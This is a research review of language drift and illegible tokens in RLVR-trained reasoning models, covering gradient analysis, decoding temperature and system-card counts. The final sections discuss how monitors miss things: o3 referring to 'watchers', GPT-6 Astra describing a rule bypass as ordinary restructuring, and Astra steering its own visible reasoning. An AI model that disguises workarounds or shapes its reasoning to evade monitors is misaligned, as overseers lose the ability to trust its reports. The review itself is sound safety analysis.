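| 8 billion | 50.7% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| 14 billion | 55.7% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

The gain was 6 to 12 points when the models sampled from the whole vocabulary, but only 1 to 4 points when decoding excluded the least likely tokens. Most of the damage in the JustRL models therefore seems to have come from tokens that top-p sampling can remove.

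It is less clear that reward had been spreading the spurious tokens. Liu and colleagues examined only correct answers and left wrong ones for future work, so they did not compare the upward pushes with the downward ones. Their remedy, STAPO, deletes the upward pushes on these tokens and keeps the downward ones. In the example with four correct rollouts out of five, this changes a useless token's average push from zero to −0.4. STAPO therefore works as a penalty on rare tokens, and it could help even if the original pushes had cancelled exactly. Lou, Xu and colleagues (*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, 2026) shrink the upward pushes on rare tokens instead of deleting them, which also makes the average push more negative. They report better results than GRPO-style baselines with four models on eight benchmarks.

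Training can't discard all rare tokens, because good ideas often start with one. When Liu and colleagues ignored every rare token in correct answers, the model's entropy collapsed and its performance fell. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports worse performance when training excludes low-probability tokens. The rare tokens that Liu and colleagues kept were often words such as "Wait" and "Let", while those they discarded were mostly digits and mathematical symbols. Their work is therefore relevant to the mechanism but is not evidence about Chinese words.

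Training on wrong answers can indirectly make rare tokens more likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that when an update lowers the probability of a common token, the lost probability goes to tokens that the model did not sample. If the common token falls from 99% to 98%, the combined probability of all other tokens doubles. Correct answers have the opposite effect, and the paper attributes the more familiar problem of shrinking entropy to them.

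### When two programs disagree about a rare token

The balance also depends on the training system working as the equations assume. Large systems typically generate rollouts with a fast program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with a more precise one, the training engine. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so their probabilities differ slightly.

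Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, prove that the difference can be larger for rare tokens. If no logit is off by more than ε, the two log-probabilities of a token differ by at most about

2ε × (1 − p)

With an ε of 0.01, the engines' probabilities can differ by a relative 0.02% or so for a token at 99%, and by about 2% for a very rare token. The errors are also biased. The inference engine is more likely to sample a rare token when it overestimates that token's probability, so the training engine tends to assign lower probabilities than the inference engine to the rare tokens in rollouts.

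Oversampling a token changes only how often its probability is updated. If the token is unrelated to correctness, the updates still average to zero, so oversampling alone should not make nonsense spread. The more plausible danger is that small errors add up over thousands of tokens until the updates no longer improve the model.

Training also collapsed in this way when the same researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with outputs of up to 16,384 tokens. Without a correction, the gap between the engines grew rapidly early in the run. Training was stable when they excluded every token whose probability was less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's. With this pruning and a filter on mismatched samples, the model's score on the 2025 AIME was 26.55% higher than the uncorrected run's best. Pruning removes unlikely nonsense tokens as well as numerical noise, so the experiment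 doesn't isolate rounding errors as the cause.

The mismatch can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that these models have a disproportionate number of large discrepancies in one direction. Limiting these large discrepancies gave the best average result among the methods compared on three such models. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that training also became stable with reweighted samples, limits on each update, and, for mixture-of-experts models, a technique called Routing Replay.

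None of this work measured foreign words, and the SPAR project did not measure the gap between its engines. The project's results point more directly to high temperature and the entropy bonus, although the Big-Math run is an unexplained exception.

### Could a model learn to use the nonsense?

The SPAR researchers think that with longer training, models might begin to use the odd tokens in their reasoning. A commenter on their post expects this by default, arguing that if the tokens are already in the text, using them occasionally must earn at least as much reward as never using them. Studies would then seem to contradict each other, because the tokens would do nothing in one model, be replaceable with ordinary words in another, and be necessary for the answer in a third.

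GRPO could reinforce Chinese words that served as a private code. On average, it neither raises nor lowers the probability of a useless token, so even a small contribution to correct answers would make the average effect positive. But the token has to contribute before training can reinforce it, and a private code could improve little on school arithmetic that the model already solves in plain English.

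The evidence on whether the SPAR models' strange tokens were a code is weak on both sides. When the researchers asked a model what its tokens meant, it couldn't explain them and sometimes discussed similar but different tokens. They take this as a sign that there was no code, but it is weak evidence because a network can use a token without being able to describe how. They also cite an experiment by Jose (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate after the unreadable parts of its reasoning were cut out. That result is also inconclusive, because the edited text was unlike anything the model would have written and could have lowered accuracy for that reason alone.

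A better test, which the SPAR researchers credit to Fabien Roger, would avoid editing a model's reasoning while it works. One copy of the original model would train on the strange outputs unchanged, and a second copy would train on the same outputs with the nonsense deleted. If the second copy solved as many problems as the first, the nonsense wasn't helping the model solve them.

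## How often foreign tokens appear in sampled and in greedy text

The number of foreign words a model writes depends on its decoding settings as well as its training. The same model can put a Chinese word in almost every answer at one temperature and in none at another. Most studies of language drift report results for a single setting, so a difference between two studies may come from decoding settings alone.

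### Why temperature matters so much in long answers

Suppose a model writes an answer of 2,000 tokens, and at every step it gives one Chinese token a probability of 0.0001 and one English token all the rest. At a temperature of 1, the share of answers that contain the Chinese token at least once is

1 − 0.9999^2000 = 18.1%

Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the power 1/T. The odds against the Chinese token are about 10,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, 518,000 to 1 at 0.7, and 464 to 1 at 1.5. The Chinese token therefore appears at least once in 0.4% of 2,000-token answers at 0.7 and in 98.6% at 1.5.

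Temperature has an even stronger effect if the same total probability is split among many Chinese tokens. With 100 of them at one in a million each, the share at a temperature of 0.7 falls to 0.05%.

Greedy decoding never selects Chinese in either example, because the English token is always more probable. In the first example, training could raise the Chinese token's probability from 0.01% to 49% without changing the greedy text. Once the probability passes 50%, greedy decoding selects the Chinese token every time. A researcher who monitored only greedy outputs would see no Chinese for most of the run and then a sudden switch to it.

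Greedy and sampled outputs can also differ in ways unrelated to language. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a code repository and returns the files a task requires. The model returned a result in 21.3% of cases with greedy decoding and 71.8% with sampling at a temperature of 0.9.

### When greedy text contains more foreign words

Greedy decoding can produce more foreign words than sampling. Suppose a Chinese token has a probability of 30% and ten English synonyms have 7% each. At a temperature of 1, sampling selects an English word 70% of the time, but greedy decoding always selects the Chinese token because it is the most probable single token. In this case, lowering the temperature makes Chinese more common.

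| Decoding | Answers containing the rare Chinese token (one rival, 2,000 steps) | Steps at which the model writes Chinese (ten synonyms as rivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.4% | 44.4% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 98.6% | 20.9% |

Top-p sampling can backfire in the same way. A cutoff of 0.75 keeps the Chinese token and seven of the ten alternatives, which raises the Chinese token's probability from 30% to 38%.

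Something like this may explain the English word "undefined" in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese solutions. If the probability is split between the two Chinese terms, the English word can be more likely than either one, even if the two together are more likely than the English word.

### One foreign token leads to another

These calculations treat every step as independent, but a Chinese word makes further Chinese more likely, because Chinese text usually continues in Chinese. Let a be the chance that the model switches to the foreign language at any given step, and s the chance that it stays there for the next token. A foreign passage then lasts 1 / (1 − s) tokens on average, and in a long text the share of foreign tokens approaches

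a / (a + 1 − s)

With a = 0.0001 again, the token rate is 0.01% if a foreign token has no effect on the next one. If s is 0.9, foreign passages last ten tokens on average and the token rate is 0.1%. If s is 0.99, the token rate is about 1%. The response rate for 2,000-token answers is 18.1% in all three cases, because it depends only on whether the model switches at least once.

The same token rate can also correspond to very different response rates. At a token rate of 0.1%, an answer of 2,000 tokens contains two foreign tokens on average. If these occur independently, 86.5% of answers contain at least one, compared with only 18.1% if they come in passages of ten.

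Marchisio and colleagues found direct evidence that foreign text in the context can make a model stray from the user's language. When they showed Command R one example exchange in a different language before the user's question, the share of answers with every line in the user's language fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. A whole example influences a model much more than one stray word does. The effect also depends on the model. With such an example, the share rose from 85.3% to 94.1% for the base version of Command R, which had not learned to answer questions.

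In their sample of 15 Chinese answers, the nine switches to English occurred in only five. If the switches were spread at random, we would expect them to affect about seven answers. This hints at clustering, but the sample is too small to establish it.

### Telling an unlikely draw from a changed preference

Comparing sampled with greedy text gives a rough indication of why foreign words appear. If they appear only in sampled text, they probably come from the tail of the distribution. The model still gives the user's language the highest probability, so a lower temperature or a top-p cut should remove most of them. If they appear in greedy text too, the model gives them the highest probability at those points, so changing the decoding settings will help much less.

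The diagnosis is more reliable if it uses only the first token of each foreign passage. Sampling one unlikely Chinese token can lead to a whole paragraph of Chinese in which every later token was the most probable one. Judging by the token rate, a reader would then think the model strongly favors Chinese, although it would have stayed in English without that first token.

Sampling can also lead to foreign text indirectly. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language when it got stuck. If a randomly sampled token causes an arithmetic error and the model gets stuck, the most probable next token may then be Chinese. Greedy decoding might never reach that point. To distinguish this from cases where sampling picked an improbable foreign token, researchers need to record the first foreign token's rank and probability as well as the text.

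Foreign words in greedy text don't prove that reinforcement learning made those words the most probable choice, because they may have been the most probable before it. Li and colleagues' greedy tests are useful because they covered several stages of training. Random sampling can't explain the jump in language switching from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to QwQ-32B-Preview in these tests, so QwQ's training must have changed which tokens are most probable.

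### Command R at five temperatures

The most complete comparison of greedy and sampled text comes from Marchisio and colleagues in 2024, before RLVR models were common. They tested Command R, an ordinary chat model, on prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese. The table shows the share of answers that contained an unexpected English word, excluding answers with a whole line in the wrong language.

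| Decoding | Six languages | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 5.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 13.5% | 4.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |

Sampling at a temperature of 1 made English words about six times as common as greedy decoding did in Chinese and eight times as common in Japanese. Most of these English words therefore came from choices that greedy decoding would not have made. In one answer, the model sampled the English word "called", which was only the third most likely token but had a probability of 22.1% after the top-p cut. Marchisio and colleagues' text gives a worse average for a temperature of 1, equivalent to 16.5% rather than 13.5%, but the scores for the six languages support the lower figure.

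The differences would probably have been larger if Marchisio and colleagues had not used a top-p threshold of 0.75 at every temperature. Changing the threshold had less effect than changing the temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, 2.6% of answers contained English words with a threshold of 0.1, compared with 3.7% with a threshold of 0.75. A temperature that low already suppresses most of the tokens a stricter threshold would remove.

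All these answers were at most 100 tokens long. If English words kept appearing at the same rate in Chinese answers of 2,000 tokens, about 57% of greedy answers and 99.7% of answers at a temperature of 1 would contain at least one. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows why response rates are less informative for long reasoning. Once nearly every answer contains a foreign word, the response rate can barely rise, even if the number of foreign words keeps growing.

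Marchisio and colleagues also gave Command R English prompts that asked for an answer in a different language. Even with greedy decoding, 25.9% of the answers had at least one line in the wrong language. The share rose to 31.6% with beam search, which kept ten partial answers at each step and looked for the one with the highest total probability.

When the prompt and answer were in the same language, beam search cut the share of answers containing a stray English word from 2.2% to 1.0%. But it increased the number of lines in the wrong language, so a single decoding setting can't fix both problems. Because beam search looks for more probable text, we would expect this result if the stray words were mostly low-probability tokens and the wrong-language lines appeared because the model gave English a higher probability.

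### Lower temperature during training

Temperature also affects training, because GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports how Llama-3.2's collapse from Ukrainian into English depended on temperature and top-p.

| Top-p | Temperature | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words on GSM8K (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
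| 1.0 | 1.0 | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 80.6 | 36.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 |

This is a test of sampling during training, not of decoding afterward. The researchers call the settings "rollout sampling parameters" and, in their conclusion, describe the remedy as reducing entropy at rollout time. In one sentence, however, they call the collapse partially controllable "at inference", which makes this less clear. They don't state which settings they used for the evaluation.

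These results suggest a difference in training. The first model wrote 96.8% of its words in English when tested, so English must have become its preferred language for these problems. Sampling from it at a temperature of 0.8 would make it write more English, not bring Ukrainian back to 81%. The evaluation settings may also have differed between rows, but that alone could hardly explain the result.

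A simple calculation suggests how a small change in temperature could have such a large effect. Suppose that early in training 1% of rollouts start in English at a temperature of 1. If the choice of language depends on a single step with two options, only 0.32% start in English at 0.8, so English would initially grow about a third as fast. A top-p cut of 0.8 could remove the English opening altogether, leaving the model no English rollouts to learn from. If this explanation is right, a lower temperature may only delay the collapse, and a longer run at 0.8 could test this. Each row also appears to come from a single run.

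Staying in Ukrainian lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 7.4 points on GSM8K and by 10.2 to 11.8 points on MATH500. On MATH500, the three models with restricted sampling were barely more accurate than Llama was before training.

Less exploration could explain part of the loss, whatever language the model uses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. Lower temperatures made the entropy more stable but led to worse results. But in the Ukrainian experiment, the run at a temperature of 0.8 was more accurate on GSM8K than the runs that used a language reward to keep the model in Ukrainian. Less exploration therefore probably explains little of the loss there.

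### Training at 1.5 and testing at 1

The SPAR researchers trained one copy of the small R1 model on Big-Math at a temperature of 1.5 and a control copy at a temperature of 1. They then sampled from both copies at a temperature of 1. The copy trained at 1.5 still wrote nonsense, mostly in place of filler words, but it often answered correctly anyway.

The lower temperature should have removed much of the nonsense. If a nonsense token has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1.5 and one other token has the rest, its probability at a temperature of 1 is about 0.1%. At that rate, the token would still appear in about 64% of 1,000-token answers. The model could therefore produce visible nonsense at a temperature of 1 even if a sensible word were the most likely choice at every step. The SPAR researchers did not report a test with greedy decoding, which would show whether nonsense had become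 the most likely choice at any step.

The result may also combine two opposing changes. The researchers suggest that the model first learned to sharpen its probabilities so it could still write coherent text at a temperature of 1.5, and only later learned to tolerate nonsense. A model that multiplied all its logits by 1.5 would write the same text at 1.5 as the original model wrote at 1. Sampling from it at 1 would be like sampling from the original model at 0.67, so its text should look cleaner than the original model's at 1.

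This might help explain why, oddly, the copy trained at a temperature of 1 wrote less readable text than the other copy on problems that the models got wrong. The researchers aren't sure of the cause. Their readability score doesn't measure how often either model produced foreign tokens.

The commenter williawa, whose forecasting model drifted into nearly meaningless English, reports a similar effect. At higher temperatures, the gibberish appeared sooner and there was more of it. The comment gives no figures.

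### Which tokens RLVR promotes

Whether RLVR is more likely to change the tail or the preferred output depends on which tokens it promotes. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Sparse but Critical*, using versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on mathematics with two RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, while DAPO has no KL penalty and lets the probability of a rare token rise further in each update.

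The trained model wrote solutions, and its predictions at every position were compared with the base model's predictions on the same text. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap. There was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL.

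Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three tokens in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and for SimpleRL the share was close to zero.

These few changes had a large effect on accuracy. Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions but substituted the SimpleRL model's tokens where the two models' predictions diverged strongly. About 38 substitutions per answer raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, roughly the SimpleRL model's level. When they did the reverse, replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens per answer with the base model's choices, accuracy fell back to about 8%. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context, but the solutions went wrong after them.

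Meng's group did not study language, but their results suggest that RLVR could most easily make a foreign word the first choice where it is already likely, such as an English technical term that ranks second or third in probability at some position in a Chinese sentence. If the term's probability rises from 40% to 50% while the Chinese word's falls from 45% to 35%, the sampled rate at that position rises by ten percentage points and the greedy rate rises from zero to 100%. The probability of a word like 护身 in an arithmetic solution would have to rise much more before greedy decoding chose it.

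Divergence was also highest, on average, near the start of an answer, where a model usually settles on a language. On these English problems, though, the early changes were probably about how to begin the solution.

The same analysis is much less informative about tokens in the tail of the distribution. If training raises a foreign token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the Jensen–Shannon divergence at that position is only about 0.00003, far below the threshold of 0.1. Yet if this happens at every position, the share of 2,000-token answers containing the token rises from 0.2% to 18.1%. For most of their measurements, Meng and colleagues also applied the top-p cut they had used to generate the text, which removes such tokens. Stray foreign words could therefore become almost a hundred times as common, and the conclusion that RLVR leaves most positions nearly unchanged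 would still hold.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that reinforcement learning lifts tokens out of the tail, but only into the middle ranks, so the model needs a higher temperature to use them. They based this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After reinforcement learning, its logits were less skewed towards high values, and its average score on four mathematics benchmarks often improved at higher sampling temperatures.

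If they are right, RLVR would raise the rate of rare tokens in sampled text long before it changed greedy text. But their evidence is indirect. They pooled the logits from all positions, so their analysis can't show whether any particular token moved up. The better results at high temperature could also have other causes, such as the model having become overconfident in its first choices.

This proposal may be consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that newly preferred tokens mostly ranked near the top before training. They looked mainly at the trained model's first few choices, and a token can rise from rank 5,000 to rank 20 without appearing among them. Tracking the ranks of Chinese tokens through an RLVR run on English problems would show whether this happens.

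### Chinese text at temperature 0

In January 2026, a developer reported foreign text from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 0. The developer was using the model in a telephone assistant for medical practices, where it had to reply with function calls in a fixed format. After a correct call that stored a phone number, the model added 乐盈, two Chinese characters that made no sense there. Other replies ended in Thai, Georgian or Armenian text, or in fragments of code. The developer never saw this with the older GPT-4.1.

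This is one user's account, without token probabilities or a count of affected replies, so it can't establish how often the problem occurs or what causes it. A temperature of 0 normally means greedy decoding, because the software can't divide the logits by zero and takes the highest one instead. If the report is accurate and decoding was greedy, 乐盈 was the most probable next token at that point. The extra text came after a complete function call, where the model should have ended its message, so it may have had no sensible way to continue once it failed to stop.

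A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, because rounding makes its logits depend slightly on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order can depend on how many other users' requests the hardware processes at the same time. Answers can also differ if the provider runs the model on different types of chip or updates its software between requests. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can send a token to another subnetwork, which can change the result further.

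Rounding errors usually change which token is chosen only if the top two are almost tied. If their logits are 20.001 and 20.000, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the text then continues differently. The same error can't put a token with probability 0.0001 ahead of one with probability 0.9999, because their logits differ by more than 9. Rounding therefore can't explain Chinese characters at temperature 0 unless they were already almost as probable as the top token or an earlier near-tie had led the model into an unusual context.

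A server fault like the one behind the Thai greeting in Claude's answers could explain the foreign tokens, since it could affect greedy decoding as well as sampling. To rule this out, someone would have to run the same weights on a different system, which outside users can't do with GPT-5.2.

Published figures can also differ between greedy runs. Marchisio and colleagues found unexpected English words in 2.8% of Command R's greedy answers in their temperature experiment and 2.2% in their beam-search experiment. Different decoding software or different prompts might explain this. Either way, a gap of about half a point between two greedy results is not worth interpreting.

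### The missing comparison

No published study appears to give the rate of foreign tokens in both greedy and sampled text for the same RLVR model. Marchisio and colleagues come closest, but they studied Command R, which isn't a reasoning model trained by RLVR. Li and colleagues tested several RLVR models, but only with greedy decoding. DeepSeek's researchers sampled from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1 during training and noticed language mixing, but they didn't report how often it occurred.

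One reason may be that greedy decoding works poorly for reasoning models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) explains that low temperatures make a model more likely to repeat the same reasoning in a loop, and that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. Researchers who follow that advice don't produce greedy results.

The comparison is still feasible. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) ran the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model on 60 logic problems, both with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.6. Greedy decoding gave 95.0% accuracy and averaged 2,800 reasoning tokens, while sampling gave 97.2% and averaged 2,724. The study did not count foreign words, but the outputs were so similar in length that checking the saved text for foreign scripts would have given comparable rates of affected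 responses.

A full measurement would need the model before and after RLVR, on the same prompts:

1. Generate one greedy answer per prompt, and repeat some of them to see how much the results vary without any deliberate randomness.
2. Generate perhaps 16 sampled answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 without a top-p cut, and another 16 at the developer's recommended settings.
3. Count foreign tokens and affected answers within the same number of tokens for every setting, and report answers that end in a loop separately, since a loop can repeat one foreign word hundreds of times.
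4. For the first token of each foreign passage, record its probability and rank, and the most probable token in the expected language.

Measuring the rate of foreign words in greedy text takes many prompts, because greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt. If none of 500 greedy answers contains a foreign word, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

Researchers can detect much smaller changes by adding up probabilities instead of waiting for foreign words to appear. At each step t of an English answer, let m(t) be the total probability of all tokens in other scripts. The chance that the model would have left the Latin script somewhere along that answer is

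1 − (1 − m(1)) × (1 − m(2)) × … × (1 − m(n))

for an answer of n tokens. Computing this for the same English texts with the model before and after RLVR would show whether training had enlarged the foreign part of the tail, even if neither model wrote a single foreign word in the test. Like any script check, it would miss Spanish or French words, and it would count Greek letters in formulas unless the researchers excluded them.

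## Foreign words in OpenAI's deployed models

Foreign words also appear in the reasoning of large commercial models, though outsiders can rarely count them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives one of the few counts, for a programming model released in February 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. The system card doesn't explain the increase.

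### One token in 180

GPT-5.3-Codex produces non-Latin tokens at about 34 times the rate of GPT-5 and 46 times the rate of the GPT-5.2 version. In 5,000 tokens of reasoning, we would expect about 28 non-Latin tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex and fewer than one from either of the others.

According to OpenAI, Apollo found that the words often formed "semantically coherent substitutions" in otherwise English reasoning, meaning that the model wrote a foreign word where an English word with the same meaning would have fitted. This is language mixing, like writing 狐狸 for "fox", and differs from the Chinese fragments scattered through the SPAR models' arithmetic. Apollo's description doesn't settle whether the model gained anything from the switch, since a foreign word can work as well as the English one without working better.

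We would expect substitution if reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that are already likely, as Meng and colleagues found in their mathematics models. This does not explain why the English word became less likely than the foreign one. A penalty for long reasoning could favour a foreign word that takes fewer tokens, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

Apollo also found that foreign words were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which makes the 0.55% harder to interpret. If one chain of thought in 100 got stuck in a loop and 55% of its tokens were Chinese, the overall rate would be 0.55% even if the other 99 contained no Chinese. Apollo's remark that the model "often" included non-English words suggests that the problem was more widespread, but OpenAI doesn't give separate rates for looping and normal reasoning. It is also unclear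 whether a foreign word might push the model into unfamiliar text where it starts to loop, or whether looping might make foreign words more likely.

The tests covered scheming, deception and sabotage, so the rate in everyday programming may differ. OpenAI doesn't say whether all three models did the same tasks, or which languages appeared. The count may include Greek letters from formulas, but these could hardly explain a 34-fold difference unless the models worked on very different problems.

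Apollo's part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no comparable figure, so it can't show whether the rate has fallen since. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so it could not have counted foreign words there.

Other companies' models have related problems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "Unexpected language switching". The company also describes the reasoning of its later model Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and as containing more jargon.

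### Chinese in o1's reasoning and Arabic in ChatGPT's answers

In January 2025, a year before Apollo's count, several users reported that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had switched to Chinese while working on questions they had asked in English. Some guessed that the training data contained a lot of Chinese, or that Chinese contractors had labelled it. Others thought that Chinese might be more efficient for some problems.

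OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model. The Chinese could have come from the reasoning or from the summariser, which could also have translated other foreign words into English. DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero later that month made it more plausible that o1 reasoned partly in Chinese, because it showed that training on correct answers could produce this behaviour, though in a different model.

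In April 2026, users reported Arabic words in ChatGPT's replies. Replies, unlike reasoning, are meant for users to read, and developers usually train them on human ratings as well. A reward that ignores the language of the reasoning therefore explains the Arabic less well than it explains the Chinese in R1-Zero's reasoning. The habit of mixing languages might have spread from reasoning to replies, sampling might have picked an unlikely token, or a server fault might have raised the word's probability, as happened with the Thai greeting in Claude's answers. The Chinese characters reported in GPT-5.2's function calls at a temperature of 0 were also in visible output, and their cause is just as uncertain.

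Screenshots can show that a foreign word appeared, but not how often this happens, because people post the strange replies and not the thousands of normal ones. Apollo's count is more useful because it covers all the reasoning tokens in its tests.

### Odd English words in o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's o3 wrote reasoning that was hard to follow even though nearly all of it was in English. In one chain of thought about a chemistry question, sensible remarks about a ring of carbon atoms alternate with lines like "But vantage illusions parted." Other words it used often were "overshadow", "disclaim" and "marinade".

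Researchers found that the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words appeared more often in answers to graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming, so they can't simply be a reaction to being tested for deception.

GPT-5 used some of the same vocabulary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published excerpts from the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that include "marinade" and "illusions". Only 0.016% of GPT-5's reasoning tokens were non-Latin in Apollo's count, so reasoning with little foreign script can still be hard to read. Misused English may even be harder to interpret than foreign words. A dictionary will give the right meaning of a Chinese word if the word is a coherent substitution, but it won't help with "marinade" if the model uses it for something unrelated to cooking.

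Some of o3's words do seem to mean something. "Watchers" apparently refers to people who might be checking the model's behaviour. "Myself" may distinguish the author of the reasoning from ChatGPT, the character who gives the answer. People who have studied the transcripts disagree about this, because o3 often seems to use "myself" interchangeably with "I".

It is much harder to find a purpose for the repetitive passages. One user gave o3 a string of words that it often uses and asked it to think until it had worked out what they meant. The model tried word lengths, first letters, synonyms and a simple cipher. Then it began to repeat the string, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row without ever commenting on the resemblance. Even if individual words in the phrase were useful, repeating it 14 times is unlikely to be an efficient way to reason.

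These loops may have a different origin from the vocabulary. According to a researcher who studied the transcripts, a version of o3 from before its safety training already used words like "Myself" and "Redwood" often, but repeated strings were far rarer. ("Redwood" presumably comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) This would mean that reinforcement learning on difficult tasks produced the vocabulary and a later stage produced most of the loops. Only a few chains of thought from the earlier version are public, so others can't easily check this. In GPT-5.3-Codex, foreign words were also more common in loops, and counting them before and after safety training could help show which stage produced them.

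### Cutting out the unreadable passages

When a model writes illegible text before a correct answer, the text may or may not have contributed to that answer. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate without its illegible passages, but the disruption from cutting them may itself have caused the drop.

An illegible passage can also contain a number or an intermediate result that the later reasoning depends on. A control experiment could cut legible passages of the same length from similar places. If accuracy fell as much, the drop from cutting illegible passages would not be evidence of anything special about illegible text.

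Researchers can translate foreign words instead of deleting them, which makes for a gentler test. They could replace each Chinese word in a chain of thought with its English equivalent and have the model continue from there. If the model's success rate didn't change, that would show that it needed the words' meaning but not the Chinese. As a control, they could replace the same number of English words with synonyms to measure the harm done by editing alone.

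The cause of R1's illegible text is also uncertain. Some people who have used R1 a lot say that its reasoning is normally long but fluent, even on hard questions. They suspect that Jose used hosting companies that had set the model up incorrectly. In their experience, a badly configured server makes R1 produce strings of unrelated words in both its reasoning and its answers. Jose replied that he still found illegible reasoning after excluding hosts marked as running a compressed version of the model. He also found that lowering the temperature made the reasoning less illegible, which suggests that much of the illegible text began with unlikely tokens.

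Jose's scores partly support the critics. On his scale, where a higher score means less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples because R1-Zero was hard to read, so we would expect a larger difference. The difference could be small because a server fault made both models look similarly bad, or because R1's extra training improved its formatting and choice of language without making difficult passages clearer.

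If the critics are right, the fall in accuracy is weaker evidence that the illegible text was useful. Random words from a faulty server shouldn't contain any reasoning, so the drop would have to come from the cuts themselves or from useful text removed along with the random words.

### When the reader is part of the problem

Whether text is legible depends partly on the reader. A person or language model that reads both English and Chinese can understand an English sentence with a Chinese noun in it. Some researchers think that o3's reasoning before safety training was closer to people's private notes than to a new language. Such notes are often full of abbreviations and half-sentences that make sense only to the writer. On this view, some of what looks like drift is text that the reader lacks the context to understand, and someone who had read thousands of transcripts would find much of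 it intelligible.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how readers can misjudge a model's reasoning. OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judge what the first had done. One test checked whether Astra asked permission before important actions. When the monitor misjudged Astra, it was often because the monitor and the grader disagreed about which actions needed permission, or because the monitor couldn't see that the user had agreed later. Astra's reasoning usually hid nothing in these cases. In two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, long chains of thought confused the monitor about details such as whether approval had come before the code ran.

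This argument has limits. No context makes 14 copies of a phrase informative, and a reader who gets used to strange words may start to see meanings that aren't there. The only way to check an interpretation is to see whether it predicts what the model does next.

For someone monitoring a model through its reasoning, the harm from foreign words depends on which words they are. At GPT-5.3-Codex's rate, more than 99% of tokens are still in Latin script, but if the model writes "delete" or "hide" in Chinese, a search for the English word will miss it. A multilingual monitor would probably catch it if the meaning is preserved. A word that has slowly acquired a new meaning is more dangerous, because a search or a monitor may find it and still lead to the wrong conclusion.

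Fluent English can also mislead a monitor. When Astra got around the rules of a programming task that it couldn't solve honestly, it often described the workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in what monitors could learn from Astra's reasoning to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and a missing explanation hinders a monitor more than a few Chinese words do.

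Astra could also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. When its chains ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of such chains, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When asked not to think about a history question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a coffee mug and still answered correctly. As a model gets better at this, readers can be less sure that its readable English shows how it reached the answer.

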